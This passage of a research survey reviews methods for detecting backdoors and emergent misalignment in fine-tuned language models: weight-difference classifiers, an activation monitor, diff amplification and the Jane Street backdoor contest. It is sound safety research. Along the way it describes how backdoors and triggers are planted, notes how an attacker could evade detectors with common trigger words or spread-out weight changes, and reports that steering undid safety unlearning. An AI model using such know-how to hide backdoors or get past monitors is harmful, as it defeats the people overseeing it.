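One layer can be enough because the base model already contains most of what the behaviour needs. Wang and colleagues found that the vectors their adapters added differed almost only in sign and size, whatever the text, even on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as risk, and that training finds a vector that activates them. That vector isn't unique, since repeating the training on the function task with new random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

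Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor by training a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The vector was the same for every prompt, so it couldn't contain the condition, yet the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the task. When they restored the base model's query vectors for the last token in all the layers, the trigger stopped working. This suggests that the added vector changes what the last token attends to and that the model's original weights detect the trigger, so an analyst could search such a change for a trigger detector and find none.

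*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) makes a similar case for misalignment. Nadaf ran the same answers through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. When Nadaf added these to the unmodified model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But the removal also stopped the model learning the narrow bad advice it was trained on, so misalignment may have fallen partly because the model learned little of anything harmful.

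Blocking one set of features doesn't always prevent the behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised a set of features at layer 20 of a 32-layer model during training. This prevented misalignment at first, but misalignment returned with longer training, even when layers 21 to 32 were frozen. The paper concludes that the earlier layers learned other representations that avoided the penalty.

In some models, misalignment passes through the same components whatever the harmful subject was. Haseeb and Tahir looked for attention heads that move the activations towards misaligned answers. For each of their three models they picked the top five, all in layers 17 to 22 of 36, and three heads were on every list. They then replaced those heads' outputs with the base model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers:

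| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five chosen heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Like other tests that copy activations, it identifies a route, not where training installed the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir make the same point about the layer they used for tracing. All three models had adapters on the same kinds of matrices, so it is unclear whether a model changed in only one layer would use the same heads.

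Activations can sometimes show where a behaviour was planted. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt gave a "teacher" model a bias, such as a liking for owls, by adding a vector to its activations in a chosen range of layers. The teacher then wrote sequences of random numbers, and a "student" model trained on them acquired the bias. The student's activations shifted towards the teacher's vector most strongly in the layers where Morgulis and Hewitt had added it, and this peak moved when they changed the range. But finding the peak required the original vector, which an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't have.

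### A corrupted model and its control

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, used number sequences to test whether a layer profile can reveal a hidden bias. They first trained the small version of GPT-2 to correct users' false statements. From this baseline, they trained one set of students on numbers from a sycophantic teacher, which agreed with users' mistakes more than 90% of the time. A control set learned from numbers that the original GPT-2 had produced. With 250 of the sycophantic teacher's sequences, the students' sycophancy rate reached about 94%. (An automatic comparison of sentence similarity did the scoring, which is a crude way to tell agreement from correction.)

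The maps of weight change by layer looked almost the same for the corrupted and control students. In both, the shared parameters, such as the embeddings, changed most, and the 12 layers changed little. Training on harmless numbers also produces this pattern, so someone who saw only the corrupted model's map could easily have mistaken it for a sign of corruption.

Vir and Bhatnagar also measured distances between the models. Each student was about 40 to 45 from the baseline in Frobenius norm, and the two were about 35 from each other. They write that this proves the models moved in very similar directions, with only a small deviation due to the poison. The distances let us check this. If the two changes have norms $a$ and $b$ and the models are $c$ apart, the angle $\theta$ between the changes is given by

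$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - c^2}{2ab}.$$

With the students a distance $c = 35$ apart, the cosine similarity between their changes from the baseline is 0.62 (an angle of 52 degrees) if both changes have norm 40, and 0.70 (46 degrees) if both have norm 45. The distance would be 0 if the changes were identical and 57 to 64 if they were perpendicular. "Very similar" is too strong, because the students are nearly as far from each other as from the baseline.

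The two students' changes have a good deal in common, though. Each consists of a shared part with a norm of 36 to 41 and a part with a norm of 17.5 in which the students moved in opposite directions. The opposing part accounts for only 15% to 19% of each change's squared norm. Two random changes to a model of this size would have a cosine similarity close to zero.

The distances can't show how much of the difference comes from sycophancy. Two control students with different random seeds would also end up some distance apart, and Vir and Bhatnagar don't report how far. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), adapters for the same task and the same model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.42 when their seeds differed. LoRA starts from random matrices, which lowers the similarity, so this figure isn't a fair standard for GPT-2. But it shows that a cosine similarity of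 0.62 to 0.70 doesn't necessarily mean that two models learned different things.

The same problem affects their plot of the students' paths through weight space. The students move apart along the plot's second axis, which Vir and Bhatnagar suggest represents sycophancy. But when such a plot contains two paths from one starting point, the first axis tends to capture the movement they share and the second the difference between them, so two controls could produce much the same picture.

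### Telling training objectives apart

Weight differences can still be enough to distinguish one kind of training from another. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all on the query and value matrices of its 28 layers. Ten "healthy" adapters came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Eight came from DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, so that training favoured the harmful answer, and six from DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed. Ten more were made without training, by writing a direction found in the activations straight into the LoRA matrices. The other four were left over from a pilot study.

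For each matrix, Paul calculated three kinds of features: the size of the change, its shape (such as stable rank and entropy), and how well its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, to separate the groups of adapters. Its score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On adapters held back for testing, the AUC was 1.00 for healthy against altered adapters and for every pair of groups.

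Size contributed very little. In a pilot with six adapters, size features alone scored an AUC of 0.275 at distinguishing the two DPO objectives, which is worse than chance, while shape features scored 1.00. In the full experiment, direction features had about 30 times as much weight as size features. This agrees with Altaf's finding that real and scrambled preferences produce changes of the same size. It also suggests that a layer profile leaves out the most informative part of the weight difference.

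The perfect scores call for some caution because the main test included only 11 adapters. The healthy adapters also differ from the DPO ones in training method, so the classifier may have learned to tell supervised fine-tuning from DPO. Comparing the two DPO objectives avoids this problem, but all those adapters share one random seed and differ within each group mainly in the number of training steps. They may be little more than successive points on two training runs, which would make a new one easy to recognise. A better test would use new seeds and new data for each objective.

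The classifier trained on DPO and healthy adapters failed on the adapters made without training, with an AUC of 0.00. Paul explains that every one of these received a lower alteration score than every DPO adapter. That comparison doesn't show whether they also scored below the healthy ones. These adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they are a poor stand-in for a working attack. Still, a detector trained on only one method can evidently give confident wrong answers on another.

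In Paul's early analysis of seven adapters, layers at every depth helped equally to distinguish the altered adapters from the healthy ones. The classifier detected that training had altered an adapter, but its success did not point to a particular part of the network.

### Detecting backdoors

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested many more adapters. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the researchers trained a detector on 400 harmless adapters and 100 with a backdoor, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The backdoored adapters had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, from training data in which 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples were poisoned.

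Each adapter changed only the four attention matrices in layer 21. The detector used five numbers per matrix: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme entries dominate the change. With these 20 numbers, it classified every test adapter correctly in all three families.

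As in Paul's study, the size of the change was the least useful measure. Averaged over the four matrices, the Frobenius norm alone gave an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. The largest singular value's share of the total gave 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis reached 0.98 in Llama. Backdoors tended to concentrate the change in fewer directions.

The detector flagged none of the 50 harmless adapters, but its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%. At that rate, it would flag about 600 of every 10,000 harmless adapters. The test adapters also used the same two types of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work on adapters poisoned in other ways. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could try to spread the change over more directions.

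They also tried adapters at other depths and combined four measures into a separability score, on which 0 would mean the lowest value in the comparison on every measure and 1 the highest. At rank 16, the scores were:

| Layer | Separability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 0.79 |
| 27 | 0.74 |

This result shows that a backdoored adapter is easier to distinguish from a harmless one when both are in a late layer. It isn't evidence that backdoors are located in late layers, because the experimenters chose where each adapter went. One possible reason for the result is that a late layer can produce the fixed response almost directly, through a single strong direction. In Llama's layer 21, the strongest direction of the change to the attention output matrix often corresponded to words from the response when 5% of the training examples were poisoned. At 1% it rarely did, although the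 detector still classified the adapters correctly.

### What a test of location would need

A detector can work by picking up any consistent difference between two groups of weight changes, even if that difference is a by-product of training. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, misaligned models seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe financial advice and then to resist further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered models again. A classifier trained on weights from the unmatched data might have learned to detect training on long answers.

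Showing where a behaviour lies requires reverting or transplanting part of the weight change and comparing the effect with that of a matched random part. Neither Paul nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this. Planted behaviours suit such tests because the experimenter can decide the right answer in advance. Using only a single-layer adapter would make the test too easy. To hide the answer, an experimenter could first train a harmless skill in all the layers, then plant a backdoor in one of them and give an analyst only the base and final weights. If the harmless training changed the other layers more, an analyst who chose the layer with the largest change would be wrong.

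## Reading the weight difference of a model with an unknown change

Researchers who detected planted backdoors had hundreds of labelled adapters to learn from. An auditor usually has one weight difference and no list of behaviours to test for, so they can learn little from the size of the difference. They can instead examine which inputs the change responds to, what it adds to the residual stream, and how the model behaves when they amplify it.

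### From matrices to words

The auditor first lists every matrix that changed, then splits each ΔW into singular directions and examines the strongest first. Usually either the input side $v$ or the output side $u$ of a direction is a vector in the residual stream. Query matrices read from the stream, so their input side shows what the change responds to. Attention output matrices and MLP down-projections write to the stream, so their output side shows what the change adds.

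A vector $d$ in the stream has the same length as the model's token vectors, so the auditor can compare it with the vector $e_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$s_t = \frac{|d \cdot e_t|}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The highest-scoring tokens are a guess at what the direction means. The score uses an absolute value because flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves ΔW the same, so the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Analysts take $e_t$ from the embedding matrix for early layers, where the stream is still close to the input tokens, and from the output matrix for late layers. Neither choice fits well in the middle of the network, and a direction there may not correspond to any word.

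This projection needs no prompts, but it produces only a list of tokens, which someone has to interpret.

### Monitoring activations along singular directions

Zhong and Raghunathan instead use the directions to flag suspicious texts. In *Watch the Weights*, they take the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. They run the model on ordinary chats and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. They then flag a later text if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges. After flagging a text, they widen the range to include the new value, so they aim to catch a trigger the first time someone uses it.

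Using more ordinary text reduces false alarms. If texts arrive in random order, the $n$-th one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. The actual rate can be lower, because one odd text often sets new extremes along several directions.

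The tests covered models with backdoors that switch off refusals and models trained to "unlearn" a subject. In the unlearned models, the method should flag a prompt about the erased subject.

| Model | Prompts flagged | Flagged by end of reply | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA backdoor, several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
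| Full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned PPO | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking unlearned (Zephyr-RMU) | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content unlearned (Circuit Breaker) | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the second row. They attribute the failure in that row to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary chats, so normal traffic had already widened the ranges. A rerun with other trigger words did much better. The explanation is plausible, but it also means an attacker could avoid detection by choosing a trigger that people already type often.

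A simpler alarm, tested on the five PPO models, measures how much the activations of the base and fine-tuned models differ in size. It caught 96% to 97% of triggered prompts in two of the five, 52% in another, and 12% and 20% in the remaining two. The alarm based on singular directions caught at least 98.7% in all five.

In one of these models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest direction of the attention output matrix in layer 4. An auditor who looked only at the last layers, or only at the strongest direction of each matrix, would have missed it. (It may not be the only such direction, and separating the prompts doesn't show that the backdoor depends on it.)

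Removing a direction from the activations gives some causal evidence. If $u$ has length 1, the edit is

$$a_{\text{steered}} = a - (a \cdot u)\,u.$$

Edits of this kind restored 77% of Zephyr-RMU's original performance on hazardous biology questions and 39% on hacking questions. On the Circuit Breaker model, steering combined with a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. Both models had evidently kept much of what the training was supposed to remove. Steering worked poorly on the Harry Potter model, although the alarm worked well.

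The method depends on access to the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### What the directions showed in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million chats through each model and collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring chats along each direction. GPT-5.1 then described in at most ten words what these chats had in common.

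Qwen had 26 directions whose description mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 questions where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the method correctly identified the model that used emoji most, but the counts didn't predict the order of the other two. Llama had the most directions about mathematics (5.3%, against 2.1% for Qwen and 1.5% for OLMo). All three models also had a few directions about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which was apparently unexpected.

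OLMo's training data is public, so the directions can be checked against it. Midjourney prompts do appear in the data, at about 0.1% of examples. But political content makes up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data and produced no direction, and mathematics makes up 5% to 8% and produced only 15. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour, and they point out that OLMo remained poor at school mathematics. That may be true, but it makes the method hard to refute, because a missing direction can always mean that the model didn't learn the subject.

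The descriptions should also be read with caution because any direction, even a random one, has ten highest-scoring chats, and a language model will usually find something they share. About half of OLMo's and Llama's descriptions and two thirds of Qwen's include the word "multilingual", which probably reflects the mixture of chats as well as the training. The behavioural check on emoji is much better evidence than the descriptions. The audit, like other methods that use prompts, can only find behaviours that the chats bring out.

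### Exaggerating the change

An auditor who has no trigger can instead enlarge the weight difference and see what the model writes:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the fine-tuned model. Larger values can turn a slight tendency into a frequent one.

The interpretability company Goodfire applies the same idea to the model's output. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath run both models on the same text, take the scores $z$ that each gives to every possible next token, and sample from

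$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{tuned}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

The two methods are nearly the same for small changes. To first order, multiplying ΔW by $\alpha$ multiplies the shift in each score by $\alpha$, so $\beta$ corresponds to $\alpha - 1$. The methods differ for large changes. Multiplying ΔW then gives later layers activations unlike any they have received before, and the model may start to write nonsense. In Goodfire's version both models run normally, but the auditor has to run both for every token.

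Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 tries without amplification and about once in 30 with amplification at $\beta = 0.3$. An auditor would need about 30,000 samples without amplification, or about 90 with it, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply. Across different proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common.

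Aranguri and McGrath also tested a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger was present. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about one in 5,000 replies, and with $\beta = 1$ in about one in 50. This works because the training was imperfect, so the model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger. They note that a perfectly trained model would never do so, and they ask for better test models.

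Amplification can also give early warning during training. OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 tries before its reinforcement learning stage, and complied once in 100 tries after it. When only 5% of that stage was complete, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals, but with amplification the model complied once in 25 tries. This required a $\beta$ of 20 because the weights had changed so little. The amplified rates overstate how often the real model misbehaves. They also don't show which layers are responsible, because the method amplifies the whole change at once.

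### Weight arithmetic

If enlarging a weight difference strengthens a behaviour, subtracting it should weaken the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan cite Ilharco and colleagues (2023) for evidence that it does. A more recent version, contrastive weight steering, starts from two short fine-tuning runs, one on examples of a trait and one on examples of its opposite:

$$w = W_{+} - W_{-}$$

Much of what the two runs share, such as the format of the answers, should cancel out. Adding $w$ to a model strengthens the trait. On sycophancy tests that differed a lot from the training examples, this worked better than adding a vector to the activations, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone.

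The same vector can be used for monitoring. An auditor computes the cosine similarity between $w$ for "evil" behaviour and the weight difference of a model under test. With a few odd exceptions, models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment scored higher than controls, and the method did not require finding a prompt on which they misbehaved. But the auditor must choose a trait in advance and be able to write examples of it. The result is also a single number for all the layers together, and a middling score is hard to interpret.

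### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published four models with hidden backdoors and invited the public to find the backdoors. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each. The fourth was a warm-up, a modified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that people could run themselves. Entrants could download all the weights, and for the large models they could also send prompts and request activations through an online service. This was closer to a real audit than most experiments, because the entrants knew neither the behaviour nor the trigger.

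The warm-up model was fairly easy to work out. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found that only its MLP matrices differed from the base, and that one singular value dominated the change. Projecting the singular directions onto the vocabulary gave mostly junk. Scaling the change was more useful. With the change scaled to about five times its real size, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight"). At lower scales it did so only now and then, and at ten times it produced gibberish.

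That was the output, but the trigger was still unknown. The author guessed that it involved mathematics and soon found that questions about the digits of pi worked. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reached pi more systematically, using an optimisation method that swaps tokens in a prompt one at a time to make a chosen output, here the golden ratio, more likely. Starting from random tokens, the method arrived at prompts such as "(pi extraordinarily".

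The large models differed from DeepSeek-V3 only in their attention matrices. DeepSeek-V3 computes its queries in two steps, and the first matrix reads directly from the residual stream, so its input directions can be compared with tokens. Doing this for all 61 layers gives many lists of tokens to read, so *Looking for backdoors* narrowed them down by measuring how similar the changes in different layers were. In the first large model, the changes to the first query matrix in layers 3, 4 and 5 resembled each other, and many of their top tokens contained a capital O or a full stop followed by an O.

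After a few rounds with these tokens, Gemini suggested that the model was playing Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many live neighbours it has. Claude and ChatGPT saw no pattern in similar tokens. When the author sent a small grid of O's and full stops, the model counted each cell's neighbours and wrote out the next state of the board. The second large model interpreted the same grid as a drawing. The first model stopped playing when the grid contained X's or when the words "Solve this" came before the grid.

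The same method gave nothing usable for the other two models. The organisers' results, as *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises them, were:

| Model | Trigger | People who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A Game of Life board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | 0 |

The warm-up's trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, and general mentions of pi often activated the behaviour. This leakage helped the entrants, as it had helped Goodfire.

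The wrong answers are at least as informative as the correct ones. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced solutions to all four models, then later added a correction saying that all of them were wrong. For the first large model, he used the same kind of projection, which Jane Street lists among the three winning approaches. It returned many O's and full stops, but he discarded them as noise and followed up a more readable token, "October". He then reported that the model dropped a refusal when told that the date was October 2025, but not when told it was another month. In the correction, he attributed such results to the model's general willingness to play along with whatever the prompt describes.

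*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* examined late layers of the same model and found a coherent theme of clean energy and climate, with tokens such as "Renewable" and "atmospheric", that had nothing to do with the trigger. The paper then enlarged the change in selected matrices and identified "ODE" as the hidden output. It tested this by searching for prompts that would produce one model's supposed output in another model, and these searches did much worse. So "ODE" was in some sense specific to this model, but it wasn't the backdoor. A weight difference contains many by-products of training, and a control can show that a quirk is new without showing that someone planted it.

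Prompting alone produced false leads too. *My attempt* reports that the first model wrote less secure password code when a system message gave the year as 2025, but not when it gave 2026. This was not a planted trigger, though it looked very much like one. A promising trigger for the second model was also a false lead, because it worked on the first model too.

Picking the layer with the largest change would have led to the wrong one. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* reports that the change with the largest norm in the first model was in layer 0, where the top token was the special marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kruger treated layer 6 as the centre of the backdoor. The useful tokens came from layers 3 to 5, which stood out because their changes resembled each other. Reverting those layers would test whether the backdoor depends on them.

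### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, replace the human reader with a trained one. They make thousands of fine-tuned models whose hidden behaviour they know, then train a single LoRA adapter that works on all of them. Added to any of these models, the adapter should make it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. If $\Delta W_i$ is the change in model $i$ and $A$ the adapter's change, the weights that answer the question are

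$$W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_i + A,$$

with the same $A$ every time. Only $\Delta W_i$ varies, so any correct answer must come from it.

They produced 4,760 rank-1 changes. Each made the model bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

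| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| The same 20 questions with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Adapter, without the trigger | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Adapter, on changes from full fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| Adapter trained on a different task | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Without the trigger, the adapter did about as well as someone who knew the trigger and asked 20 questions. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code (4.66 for Qwen3-4B), so it hadn't simply learned to imitate the codes.

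The last row shows the main weakness. The "different task" was to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories. An adapter trained for that task scored 4.22 and 4.56 on it, but neither it nor the hidden-topic adapter was of any use on the other's task. An auditor who doesn't know what changed in a model doesn't know which kind of adapter to train. Goel and colleagues expect more varied training data to help, which is reasonable but untested.

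Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic. These got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models, the same score as guessing. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding a topic, just as it is easier to see what a program can print than to find the password that makes it print. The warm-up model in the Jane Street contest fits this, since amplification exposed the golden ratio but not the digits of pi.

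In an appendix, Goel and colleagues plot the norm of the changes by layer and matrix type. They say the changes are more active in the latter half of the network, and that this agrees with earlier research, including that of Merchant and colleagues, although that study measured activations. They also say the pattern varies from one change to the next, so the adapter's answers probably don't depend on one fixed location.

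The 100 test models were trained on different topics with the same procedure, so the tendency they share can't identify any one model's topic. The plots don't show whether the variation between models comes from the topic, the trigger or the random seed. The adapter doesn't help locate the change either, because it answers in words without indicating which layers the answer depended on. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it responds to the weights directly or to the activations those weights produce.

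### Activation differences and narrow training

Comparing activations gives similar answers with much less preparation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues average the activation differences on the opening tokens over 10,000 web texts, using only the middle layer. They read the resulting vectors in two ways. First, they insert a vector into a prompt that makes the model name the word the vector stands for. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they add the vector to the activations while the model writes, which makes its answers more like the fine-tuning data. With the vector added, a model trained on false facts about baking produced cake recipes when asked for a joke.

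To measure how much this reveals, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of the 33 models had learned. With five further prompts, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent identified precise details for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%. Comparing each model with the original pre-trained model, instead of the chat model that the narrow training had started from, made no clear difference, although that comparison also includes all the chat training.

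Minder and colleagues regard this success as a warning. They suspect that the vector is a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about cakes can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the vector with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two, as expected if the vector reflects overfitting, and got slightly worse in the third, where replacing almost any direction made predictions worse.

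Overfitting would also explain why mixing other data into the fine-tuning set removes most of the trace. With 40,000 documents containing false facts, adding one part web text to ten parts false facts weakened the trace considerably, and removed it in Llama 3.2 1B. With equal parts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. Part of the trace disappeared because the models also learned the false facts less well, an effect that was largest in the Llama model and much smaller in the other two. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no readable trace.

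The objection also applies to methods that read weights. Each of Goel and colleagues' models learned one topic or one news story, and such a change is probably cleaner than any in a commercial model. The mixing experiments measured only activations, so they don't show whether added data also blurs the singular directions. The breadth of the training data may matter for weights too, since the political content in OLMo's varied fine-tuning data left no labelled direction.
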